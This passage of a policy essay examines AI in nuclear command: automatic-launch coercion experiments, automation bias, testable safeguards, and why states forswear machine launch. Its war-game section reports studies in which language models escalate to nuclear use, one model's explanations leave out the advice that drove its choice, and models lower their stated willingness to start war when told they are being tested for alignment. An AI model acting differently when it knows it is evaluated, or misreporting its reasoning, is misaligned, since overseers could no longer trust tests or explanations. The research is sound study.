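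But explicit threats of both kinds did all three when compared with the ambiguous threat. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that leaders usually avoid explicit nuclear threats, so a vague warning may be the more realistic alternative to an automated one. Compared with a vague warning, an automated threat would harm the coercer, though probably later than it helped. Britain would need years to turn higher military spending into more weapons, while the crisis over Estonia might last weeks. The experiments also measured opinion only in the country under threat. Russia's leaders might care more about the reaction in China or India, which nobody has tested.

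The loss of control is a stronger reason not to automate launch. In the first experiment, between 42% and 47% of participants still supported crossing the line after an explicit threat. Some probably thought Russia was bluffing, and others may have felt bound by NATO's promise to defend Estonia. If NATO's governments reasoned the same way and the machine was real, Putin would get a nuclear war he had hoped to avoid.

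Suppose NATO backs down 50% of the time when Putin controls the weapons and 59% of the time when a machine does, which treats the MPs' nine points as a change in probability. NATO still fights 41% of the time. Putin could decide not to fire in those cases if he controlled the weapons, but the machine would fire. Using the machine therefore gives him a nine-point better chance of keeping Estonia and a 41% chance of nuclear war. If he would never have fired himself, this makes sense only if he values keeping Estonia more than four times as much as avoiding that war.

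The calculation is very different if the machine is almost certain to work. If NATO backed down 99% of the time, Putin would gain 49 points at a 1% risk, and a reckless leader might accept that. Schelling set a similar condition, writing that it would not be crazy to make war automatic if one could be sure that the other side understood the consequences and "would have control over themselves". The experiments came nowhere near that certainty.

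A leader could escape the danger of automatic launch by keeping a secret override. But his rival would expect this, especially if the leader seems sensible, and would find the threat less believable. Automatic launch is therefore probably most tempting to a leader who already looks reckless, or who expects to lose power or his life if he backs down.

The American strategist Herman Kahn considered such machines in 1960. He wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents, according to *Herman Kahn*, a collection of extracts from his books (Wohlstetter, 2010). An automatic system could do well on the first four criteria but badly on the last two. Kahn also reported that most people preferred an accident-proof force that a clever attack could defeat to an invulnerable one with a 1% risk of accidental war. Of the threat of general war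 over minor provocations, he wrote, "If credible, the threat is too dangerous to be lived with."

### A temptation without a known programme

In their 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz conclude only that states "may be tempted" to use automatic launch for coercion. They do not recommend automatic launch or claim that any government is preparing to use it this way. They describe Perimeter, the main precedent, as fundamentally defensive.

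A machine built for coercion, like any deterrent, is pointless "if you keep it a secret", as the scientist in the film *Dr. Strangelove* complains (quoted in *Strangelove redux*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). No nuclear power has announced that a computer will start a nuclear war if a rival crosses a particular line, which is fairly good evidence that none is using such a machine now. But we can infer little from this about what a desperate government might do, since it could build one secretly in peacetime and reveal it only in a crisis.

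## How much does the promise cover if AI shapes what leaders see?

Few people openly want a computer that can start a nuclear war by itself, but many more want computers that help officers and leaders understand a crisis. The Lima statement leaves governments free to build the latter. A program could report that an attack is under way, predict the enemy's next move and recommend a strike, and if the president then approved the strike, a human would still have made the decision.

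In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, the retired American general Jack Shanahan (2026) argued that the most consequential dangers "may not come from giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons". He worries more about software that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe. Shanahan separates command and control, meaning the exercise of authority, from NC3, the hardware and software that make it possible. AI can change what a leader knows without changing the leader's authority.

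### Five uses the wording leaves open

Early-warning software identifies whether an object is a missile, as in Northrop Grumman's project for the US Space Force. Sensor-fusion software combines satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports into one picture. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which adapts commercial technology for military use, has announced plans for a sensor-fusion system that would also find connections analysts might miss, according to Agahi.

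AI could also predict an opponent's moves, for example by estimating whether Russia would use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on one of its bases. It could draft the options a president chooses from and plan the strikes, matching weapons to targets.

Conventional forces already use AI to plan strikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes an American system called Maven. Using Maven, a US Army corps needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days.

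The AI's output is easier to check in some of these uses than in others. A second sensor can show whether an object is a missile, but there is no comparable way to check whether an enemy would have backed down. Errors in prediction are therefore harder to notice, and they also enter the process closer to the decision. The three-power formula, which covers only "critical" actions, might apply to all five uses or to none.

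### What the militaries have disclosed

In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted him in the Arms Control Association speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). In October 2024 an earlier commander said that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and could help integrate nuclear and conventional forces.

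"Integral" is a strong word, but the commander did not say which data he meant, and they could be anything from missile tracks to maintenance records. He also had a reason to sound enthusiastic, because he was describing how his command was following a Pentagon initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce.

Scharre and Depp (2026) describe a more limited role for AI in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*. They write that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattacks. Both accounts could be accurate, since Strategic Command may use AI every day to sort data while the Pentagon puts most of its effort elsewhere.

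Much less is public about China and Russia. Kimball wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all racing to put AI tools into nuclear command systems, but he did not describe any Chinese or Russian system. Kahn and colleagues write that all three are experimenting with AI in their command structures, but they are referring to conventional combat. When an interviewer asked Scharre and Depp how other nuclear powers were using AI in nuclear systems, they began with the Lima statement, which is a promise and doesn't describe anyone's equipment. China and Russia keep such systems secret, so the lack of public evidence is a poor guide to how far either has gone.

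### Keeping the choice and losing the substance

The most obvious way for a leader to lose control without giving up authority is to run out of time. If an AI assessment fills the few minutes that a president has during an attack and nobody in the room can reconstruct how the program reached it, the president can still say no, but has little basis for doing so. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes the further point that faster AI could itself shorten the time available, until people have to rely on it just to keep up. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit.)

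A leader can also end up with only one source of information. Officers exposed the false alarm of November 1979 by comparing NORAD's display with direct sensor data. A display that combines data from several sources is easier to read than separate displays, but if it replaces them, officers can no longer make that comparison.

Losing an independent check can greatly weaken the evidence for an attack. Suppose an alert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real before any sensor data is considered. A radar and a satellite each report an attack wrongly 1% of the time and never miss a real one. If both independently report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 50%. If one faulty program processed both signals, the president's screen would look the same, but the second report would add nothing and the chance would be only about 1%.

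Finally, people may not check a machine even when they have the time and data to do so, which is called automation bias. Kahn and colleagues distinguish two forms. People may fail to act because the machine raised no alert, or act because it gave them bad advice. In nuclear warning, the first error would mean missing a real attack, and the second would mean responding to a false alarm.

### An experiment with a wrong warning

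Tao's undergraduate thesis, *AI-nuclear integration*, tested 113 people in five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, participants had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first.

One group had no AI. The other two also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao controlled what it showed. After each of the first four crises, the participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI performed well all four times for one of the AI groups, but failed once for the other, giving an absurdly high warning in a low-risk crisis.

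In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Of the people who had only seen the AI perform reliably, 31.4% launched a strike, compared with 8.8% of those without AI and 9.1% of those who had seen it fail.

With 113 participants, those percentages correspond to 11 of 35 people, 3 of 34 and 4 of 44. The main result therefore comes from about eight extra people who struck, which is enough to take seriously but too few to measure the effect precisely. Most participants (68%) said they had no significant relevant expertise. Tao also points out that no group received the same advice from a human, so the participants might have deferred to any confident expert.

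A real crisis could make the bias weaker or stronger. Officers would be far more careful with a real nuclear strike than with a survey question. But they would also be under more stress, and they might have worked with the AI for years instead of seeing it succeed four times.

That long experience is a problem because people check a machine less when it is nearly always right. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias with tools that were constantly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. For example, if a warning program is wrong once in 1,000 alerts and officers catch 90% of its errors, ten errors get through in every 100,000 alerts. If engineers then make the program ten times more accurate, but the officers, who now almost never see it fail, catch only 10% of its errors, nine still get through, so complacency cancels nearly all of the improvement.

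Adding a second AI to check the first might not help much either. Tao gave the same crises to two older language models, ten times for each version of the test. In the fifth crisis, GPT-3.5 launched in none of the ten runs without AI advice and in nine of the ten with reliable advice. For GPT-4, launches rose from none to four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the advice and described the warning data as dangerous. An officer who asked such a model for a second opinion would have received the first AI's error again, presented as independent analysis.

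### Soldiers may trust machines too little

Evidence from military samples is more reassuring about automation bias. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

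Kahn and colleagues think military training, which at West Point includes work with AI, may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. Tao's result fits that explanation, since a single visible failure in training brought launches back to the level seen without AI. However, identifying a target in a survey is much easier than judging a nuclear warning, and cadets are decades away from the posts where officers do that.

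In a larger study, researchers tested a replica of an AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, especially when a strike risked killing many civilians. If nuclear officers react the same way, they are less likely to launch on a false AI warning than Tao's participants were.

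But distrust is only safe when the machine recommends an attack. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An officer who distrusted AI in general might likewise ignore a program that had correctly identified a nuclear alarm as false.

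### War games between language models

Researchers have also tested what language models recommend in nuclear crises. The largest test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country each model was advising. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

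In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The two nuclear options together made up 31% of answers when models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in games where each move affected the next. The powers were loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and the conflict reached threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, when simulated accidents made its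 moves more extreme than it had chosen. No model made a concession or surrendered in about 650 choices.

Part of the gap between 95% and 2% arises because Payne counts games, and an average game involved about 31 choices by the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear, 47% of games would include nuclear use. A 9% chance per choice would be enough to reach 95%.

The rules probably explain much of the rest. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won. The rules therefore directly rewarded a model for escalating further than its opponent. Deadlines also mattered, since GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one.

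How often Claude models choose to use nuclear weapons depends heavily on the set-up. In Jensen and colleagues' questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose nuclear use. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold 86% of the time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its leaders expected it to win a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, the model launched in 93% of 30 runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Differences between the Claude versions seem unlikely to explain most of the range from zero to 93%.

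A reassuring test result may not predict how a model behaves once deployed. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a full-scale war against another country. The average was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models that he was testing their alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score dropped.

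In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran some of the first such games, between invented countries. Jensen and colleagues recount that most of the models in those games escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Later studies use better models and more realistic questions, but the models' behavior is still unpredictable.

None of these studies can show how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president. Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A military system would have its own instructions and classified data, and staff would read its advice before any leader did. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so their figures do not show whether models are more aggressive than generals. The abstract for *Devil on the Shoulder*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests that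 AI advice may systematically push leaders towards aggression. That is possible, but results that vary this much with the wording of the question cannot establish it.

Answers to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions suggest that AI advice is unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see a single confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one.

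### The case for more AI

People misjudge crises even when no AI is involved. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) cites the Cuban missile crisis, in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear powers close to catastrophe. The right comparison is between people who have AI and people who don't. An AI adviser with serious faults could still improve on a tired group of officials who all agree with each other.

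AI could also give leaders more time. In 1979 officials took almost six minutes to establish that the NORAD warning was false. Software that did the same job in one minute would have saved almost five, which is a lot when the president may have fewer than ten. Agahi adds that analysts may struggle to keep up with the growing volume of satellite and radar data during a crisis, so without AI they could overlook evidence that an alarm is false.

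A government could give those five minutes to the president or use them to launch sooner. Military planners who value "decision advantage" want to act faster than the enemy, and if both sides use the time this way, neither gains any time to think.

In 2024 Scharre and Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks. In June 2026 they reported that the big changes had come in conventional war, where the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. If they are right that nuclear uses have a low priority, American nuclear forces have so far had little of the benefit or the danger.

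The case for AI is most convincing for early warning. An alarm is either true or false, engineers can test a program against past launches, and a program that rejects false alarms makes war less likely. The case is much weaker for predicting an enemy's reaction or recommending a strike, because nobody has the data to show that a program is right.

### Rules that someone could test

Shanahan called the Lima statement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would turn it into concrete measures. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A useful safeguard would be specific enough that a government could fail to meet it. The table lists five candidates.

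| Rule | What an inspector could check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent warning sources | Whether both depend on the same program or data | A single merged display is quicker to read |
| Minimum decision time | How long leaders have to decide in exercises | It can rule out launch on warning |
| No strike recommendations from AI | What the software displays in exercises | An estimate alone can still sway people |
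| Drills with planted AI errors | The share of false warnings that crews reject | Crews may guess that it is a drill |
| Automated "firebreaks" | Whether the system blocks forbidden actions | An enemy might find a way to trigger the block |

The United States already wants two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. With AI, the rule would also have to cover the software, because a radar and a satellite that feed the same model are not independent. Tao recommends running separate AI systems in parallel, training them differently and never letting one read another's output.

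A minimum decision time would be harder for governments to accept. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to detect an attack and brief the president, and seven more to send the order and fire. If a missile arrives after 30 minutes, the president has 11 minutes to decide, so a ten-minute minimum is just possible. If a submarine-launched missile arrives after 15 minutes, there is no time left to decide. A government that promised ten minutes would have to be willing to let that missile hit before responding. Kimball proposes moving away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would make such a promise much easier to keep.

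Extending the Lima statement to ban strike recommendations might achieve less than it seems to. In Tao's experiment, the AI gave both a recommendation and a 67% estimate, so it is unclear which made people strike. People who had always seen the AI succeed raised their own estimates of the danger, which suggests that the number alone had some effect. A stricter rule would require the software to show the evidence for and against an attack without an overall score. Tao goes further and proposes a temporary moratorium on opaque AI models in nuclear decision support, including high-level early warning.

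Drills are probably the cheapest measure, and Tao's results support them directly. A command could insert 100 false AI warnings into its exercises over a year and count how many the crews reject. Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to hold technical talks on firebreaks, which would be limits built into command systems to stop AI from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation.

No nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect the software in its command system, because the rival could use what it learned to attack the system. Governments would have to do most of the checking themselves. NTI proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out "fail-safe reviews", periodic independent examinations of how its weapons might go off by accident or without authority. It also proposes that these reviews now cover AI. A government could publish a summary without revealing the details, but a rival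 would have to take it on trust.

Agreement may still be more likely on AI and nuclear weapons than elsewhere in arms control. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept, reasoning that the overlap between the two fields could offer more room for cooperation than other parts of either one.

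## Is the restraint explained by low usefulness or by stigma?

Governments have agreed to none of the testable rules for AI advice, but seven nuclear powers have promised in some form to keep humans in control of their weapons. Holding back from automatic launch and promising to hold back are separate acts that may have separate causes. The Soviet Union kept officers in its Perimeter system without having promised to. A government could also affirm human control in public while developing a machine to replace the humans.

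### Four explanations

Low usefulness is the simplest explanation. A state with submarines at sea can already count on retaliating, so automatic launch would add a little deterrence and a real risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) draw on past attempts to restrict weapons to argue more generally that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising relations between states. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than poison gas, yet states have outlawed gas and kept nuclear weapons. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the greater value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control most often succeeds for weapons that are "not especially valuable".

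If low usefulness explains the restraint, we would expect secure states to give up automatic launch easily but keep the AI tools they want. We would also expect officials to talk about errors and alternatives, and interest in automatic launch to revive wherever leaders doubt that their forces or command links would survive an attack.

The stigma explanation is that people believe a human must be responsible for any mass killing, meaning someone who judged that particular attack, could have refused, and can answer for it afterwards. A president who orders a strike meets this standard, however terrible the order, but a machine can't. A person who believes this would therefore reject even a machine that never made a mistake.

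The closest model for a stigma against automatic launch is the nuclear taboo. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999), a study of American decisions about nuclear use, defines the taboo as a belief about behaviour. For nuclear use to be taboo, it isn't enough that nobody has used the weapons in war since 1945; people must also think that nobody should. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that a similar belief restrained the use of chemical weapons. Their work isn't about machines, so it applies to automatic launch only by analogy. If the analogy holds, we should see officials calling automatic launch wrong even where it would help them, advocates having to defend their character as well as their reasoning, and vulnerable states holding back as much as secure ones.

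Leaders may also refuse to give away their own power. Lamberth and Scharre cite the papal bans on the crossbow as an attempt to suppress a weapon that threatened rulers' power. A president who alone can start a nuclear war might guard that authority just as jealously against a computer and the engineers who program it. If so, he would probably be equally unwilling to share it with generals, but would welcome machines that carry out his orders, because they have no crew that might refuse.

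Finally, the promise may not bind anyone. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command, so a government could break the promise with little risk. If governments see the promise this way, we should expect them to prefer vague wording and refuse to give details. This would explain why governments make the promise but not why they hold back, so it is compatible with any of the other explanations.

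### How the explanations fare

| Evidence | Low usefulness | Stigma | Leaders' power | Free talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States forgo the machine's launch decision but keep AI for warning and planning | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Officials talk mostly about errors, benefits and responsibility | Fits | Weak support | Some support | No bearing |
| Lowther and McGiffin openly proposed an American dead hand | Fits | Against a strong taboo | No bearing | No bearing |
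| No nuclear power voted for resolution 80/23 | Little bearing | Slightly against | Fits | Mixed |
| The Soviet Union kept officers in Perimeter | Fits | No moral reason on record | Mostly against | Can't explain it |

People usually cite the pattern in the first row, but it doesn't help us choose between the explanations. A state would show this pattern if it found only automatic launch unhelpful, but also if it wanted a human to order every strike, if its leader was protecting his authority, or if its government wanted easy publicity.

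Officials' reasons are more informative. The sponsors of resolution 80/23 had no nuclear weapons and little to lose by condemning machine launch as immoral. Yet the preamble the UN General Assembly adopted is about malfunctions, intrusions, biased data and shorter decision times, which could lead to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use". The sponsors never wrote that a machine should not be the one to kill. They may have chosen technical language to win over the nuclear powers, but the other delegations argued in the same terms. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about AI errors, partly because the wording might overstate the danger, according to the United Nations transcript. Pakistan complained that the text ignored risks outside command systems and differences in how states manage theirs, RSIS reports.

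The language of responsibility comes closest to a moral reason. But the sentence on responsibility in China's 2025 white paper, quoted by the Arms Control Association, says the purpose of human control is "to prevent unauthorized actions", which is a commander's worry about losing control. Leaders' desire to keep their power would explain Russia's stress on oversight by its highest leaders and Britain's promise of "political" control at least as well as a moral rule would.

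Open advocacy of a dead hand is evidence against a strong taboo. Price and Tannenwald describe a case where the taboo was strong. In the 1970s somebody proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Thomas Schelling recalled seeing American arms control and energy experts reject the idea "unanimously" and "without argument", as if the objections were too obvious to mention. When Lowther and McGiffin proposed a dead hand, critics did argue against it, and the two later made the proposal again.

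### What the votes and Perimeter add

None of the nine nuclear powers voted for resolution 80/23, although a government that thought its words had no consequences could have voted for it and then ignored it. RSIS infers that they wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create.

In the statement that explained their vote on AI, France, Britain and the United States also denied that the treaty banning nuclear weapons contributes "in any way" to customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept. India did not want the AI resolution to stigmatise a whole technology. These governments evidently think that words can come to bind them. That weakens the explanation that UN texts are talk without consequences for the states involved, although the much narrower Lima statement could still have been.

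The votes are weaker evidence about stigma, because the resolution covered all of nuclear command. A government could abhor letting a machine launch nuclear weapons and still refuse to give the UN a say in its radar software.

Perimeter is more informative because Soviet leaders kept it secret and had no audience to please. A wish to keep power can't explain why they preferred officers to a machine, because the officers gained authority only when the leaders were dead or cut off and had no power left to lose. A leader who feared a coup should, if anything, have preferred the machine. Eisenhower's predelegation and the British letters to submarine commanders also show that leaders will share launch authority when they think deterrence requires it, so the wish to keep power is at best part of the explanation.

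Lamberth and Scharre's work makes the Soviet case more puzzling. They stress reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will answer a violation in kind. They also cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Yet Soviet planners rejected the automatic trigger in secret, with no American concession in return. A state would do that if it didn't much want the trigger, or if its officials had a firm moral objection. The surviving accounts cover only a few officials, but they record worries about risk rather than morality, which favours the first explanation.

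North Korea is the other useful comparison because it probably has the most to gain from automating launch decisions. It has not promised to keep them under human control, and its nuclear law provides for an "automatic" strike. If that means a strike launched by a machine, restraint is weakest where automation is most useful, as the low-usefulness explanation predicts. But the law is ambiguous, and a government that ignores many other international norms might ignore one against automated launch too.

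### Listening for a taboo

Tannenwald looks for evidence of a norm in records of what officials said. If only material interests mattered, leaders would discuss escalation, other drawbacks, available weapons and alternatives. If a taboo mattered, some of them would also mention it, which she calls "taboo talk". They might treat other people's disgust as a drawback, or share it and say that their country simply doesn't do such things.

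Both kinds appear in her account of the Korean War. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that atomic bombing might achieve no more than conventional bombing yet have a "vastly different" effect on world opinion. General Matthew Ridgway, who later took command in Korea, wrote that using nuclear weapons for anything less than retaliation or national survival was "the ultimate in immorality".

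Officials can say such things for show. Tannenwald replies that some officials who felt constrained resented it. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others. Price and Tannenwald write that in 1953 hostile public opinion worried the two men more than any material obstacle. This is persuasive because people seldom invent a constraint they want to be rid of.

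The same test gives little evidence of a stigma against automatic launch. The people in Eisenhower's position here are those who wanted automatic launch and didn't get it. Oleg Belyakov, a Soviet party official, complained in 1985 that automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention, but not that anyone thought it immoral. Lowther came closer when he said that Russia and China lack "moral qualms", which implies that Americans have them and that this is a handicap. One phrase from one advocate is weak evidence, but more remarks like it would support the stigma account.

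Statements that sound like a moral taboo can be misleading, because people also distrust machines for reasons unrelated to morality. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation in nuclear forces, cites experiments in which people chose human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. A general who says he would never let a computer launch a missile may be expressing a principle or the same distrust. Asking whether he would accept a more reliable machine wouldn't settle which, since he might refuse out of distrust, as people in the experiments did.

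The British experiments on coercion also offer a little evidence about stigma. In the first experiment, an automated threat didn't provoke more backlash than one under Putin's control, as one might expect if the public thought machine launch uniquely shameful. But Schwartz and Horowitz didn't ask whether automatic launch was wrong.

### Is the nuclear taboo itself real?

The analogy with the nuclear taboo depends on the taboo being strong, which critics doubt. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment, found that Americans have only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judge their use largely by military utility. In later experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear strikes even when a foreign country carried them out. People who had absorbed a taboo would presumably condemn foreigners who broke it.

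These results are less damaging than they look. None of the targets in the foreign-strike scenarios had nuclear weapons, and survey respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their choices. Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about leaders, who do have to live with them. She also describes a change in who had to justify themselves. In 1945 it was the few officials who doubted the wisdom of using the bomb, and 80% of Americans approved of its use afterwards. Later it was anyone who proposed using a nuclear weapon.

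Advocates of automatic launch already bear the burden of proof, as Lowther and McGiffin's own caution suggests, but this may not reflect a taboo, since people who propose something dangerous usually have to justify it. If support for the much older nuclear taboo weakens when a strike looks useful, a stigma on machine launch would probably weaken too.

### Can a norm make a weapon useless?

Price and Tannenwald object to treating usefulness and stigma as competing explanations, arguing that norms help determine what counts as useful. On their account, armies entered the Second World War poorly prepared for chemical warfare partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. A historian who attributes the absence of gas warfare to poor preparation therefore leaves out part of the reason the armies were unprepared.

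Price and Tannenwald also deny that gas was useless. During the war, the United States tested whether gas would work against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on Pacific islands, and even the most cautious assessments concluded that it would. Price and Tannenwald say that Japan posed no threat of retaliating with gas. The United States still didn't use it. This is a serious problem for the rule that states ban only what they don't value, though Lamberth and Scharre claim only that arms control succeeds "most often" for weapons that states don't value.

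Something similar could have happened with automatic launch. If officers regard the idea as disreputable, nobody funds the sensors, writes the doctrine or collects the test data, so the system stays unreliable. Its unreliability then looks like a neutral technical reason to reject it.

The argument applies to the risks better than to the benefits. Automatic launch adds little for Britain or the United States mainly because they have submarines, which they built to protect their deterrent, not out of distaste for automation. Values do affect the assessment of risk. The break-even calculation for a false launch treated an accidental nuclear attack on another country as equally bad as suffering one. A government that cared nothing for foreign lives would accept a higher rate of false launches, though fear of retaliation would still limit it. An official's judgment that automatic launch is too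 risky may therefore be partly moral.

The stigma theory becomes impossible to refute if its supporters count officials who call automatic launch wrong as evidence for it, and also count those who call it useless, on the grounds that stigma shaped their judgement. To avoid this, a supporter has to show that the norm came first and changed a particular assessment. Price and Tannenwald attempt this for gas, where the legal ban came before the weapons existed. Nobody has yet done it for automatic launch, and the Soviet designers, at least, developed a working concept before their superiors rejected it.

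### Two causes, each of them enough

The main difficulty with using the Lima statement as evidence about morality is that either low usefulness or stigma would have been enough to explain the restraint. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Similarly, if a man hates the taste of alcohol and belongs to a religion that forbids it, turning down a whisky doesn't show how devout he is.

Suppose an analyst thinks a government is equally likely to have or not have a real moral objection to automatic launch. If an automatic launch system would be nearly useless, the government will almost certainly hold back either way, say 98% of the time without the objection and 99.5% with it. Its restraint should raise the analyst's estimate that the objection exists from 50% to about 50.4%. If the system would be very useful, the government might hold back 20% of the time without the objection and 70% with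 it. Restraint would then raise the estimate to about 78%. The numbers are invented, but as in the first case, restraint is weak evidence of a moral objection whenever holding back also serves the government's interests.

Tannenwald recognised this problem and chose cases where the United States could have used nuclear weapons without fear of nuclear retaliation. Even these cases don't clearly separate stigma from low usefulness. During the Korean War, the head of the US Air Force dropped his largest conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely damaged it. He reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy it, but the United States never used one. It seems to have given up a military advantage by holding back, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff also had military reasons for caution, including a small stockpile that they wanted to keep for Europe and the fear that a disappointing result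 would weaken deterrence elsewhere.

The best test of whether stigma explains the restraint on automatic launch would be a state that had little warning time, expected few of its weapons to survive a first strike, and trusted the machine. If its leaders still refused to use the machine and wrote in private records that doing so would be wrong, stigma would be the natural explanation. If they refused only until the machine became reliable, the explanation would be the risk of error.

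Another proposal is a machine that could block a nuclear strike, for instance when the sensors disagreed, but could never start one. Reactions to it would separate stigma from leaders' desire to keep power. Someone who wants a human to decide on every killing has no reason to object, since the machine kills nobody, but a leader who wants to keep his power should object strongly. Predelegation has the opposite effect, because the leader gives up power but a human still decides. Leaders have been willing to accept predelegation in the past, which favours stigma over power as the explanation, though low usefulness explains it just as well.

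### How a convenient promise can gain moral force

Even if the nuclear powers promised human control because it required no sacrifice, their motive in 2024 need not determine how binding the promise will be in 2050. States have made convenient promises that later became hard to break, and Price and Tannenwald trace one of them in detail.

In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Nobody had yet developed such a shell, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered. In 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from canisters. Lamberth and Scharre note that the wording of the ban technically allowed this. Both sides went on to use gas throughout the war, which made the ban look worthless.

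Diplomats nevertheless returned to the idea of banning gas. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed for a complete ban instead, and the delegates agreed because they thought a ban was neither new nor important. The treaty never came into force because France objected to its rules on submarines and refused to ratify it, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The delegates at Geneva had met to discuss the arms trade and decided that they had no authority to create a new rule, so they presented the ban as reaffirming an old one. Price and Tannenwald think agreement would have been unlikely without the declaration of 1899.

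The moral change came more slowly. In the 1920s an American senator, David Reed, could still publicly defend gas as kinder than bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but didn't admit it until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule against gas. Iraq evidently expected to suffer consequences for using it.

Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* attributes the nuclear taboo partly to a grassroots movement against nuclear weapons and partly to Cold War power politics.

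States have taken the first of these steps with the human-control promise. The preamble to resolution 80/23 builds on the Lima statement, much as the diplomats of the 1920s built on The Hague. Timing may also help, since no nuclear power is known to rely on automatic launch, and Lamberth and Scharre think it can be easier to ban a weapon before armed forces come to rely on it.

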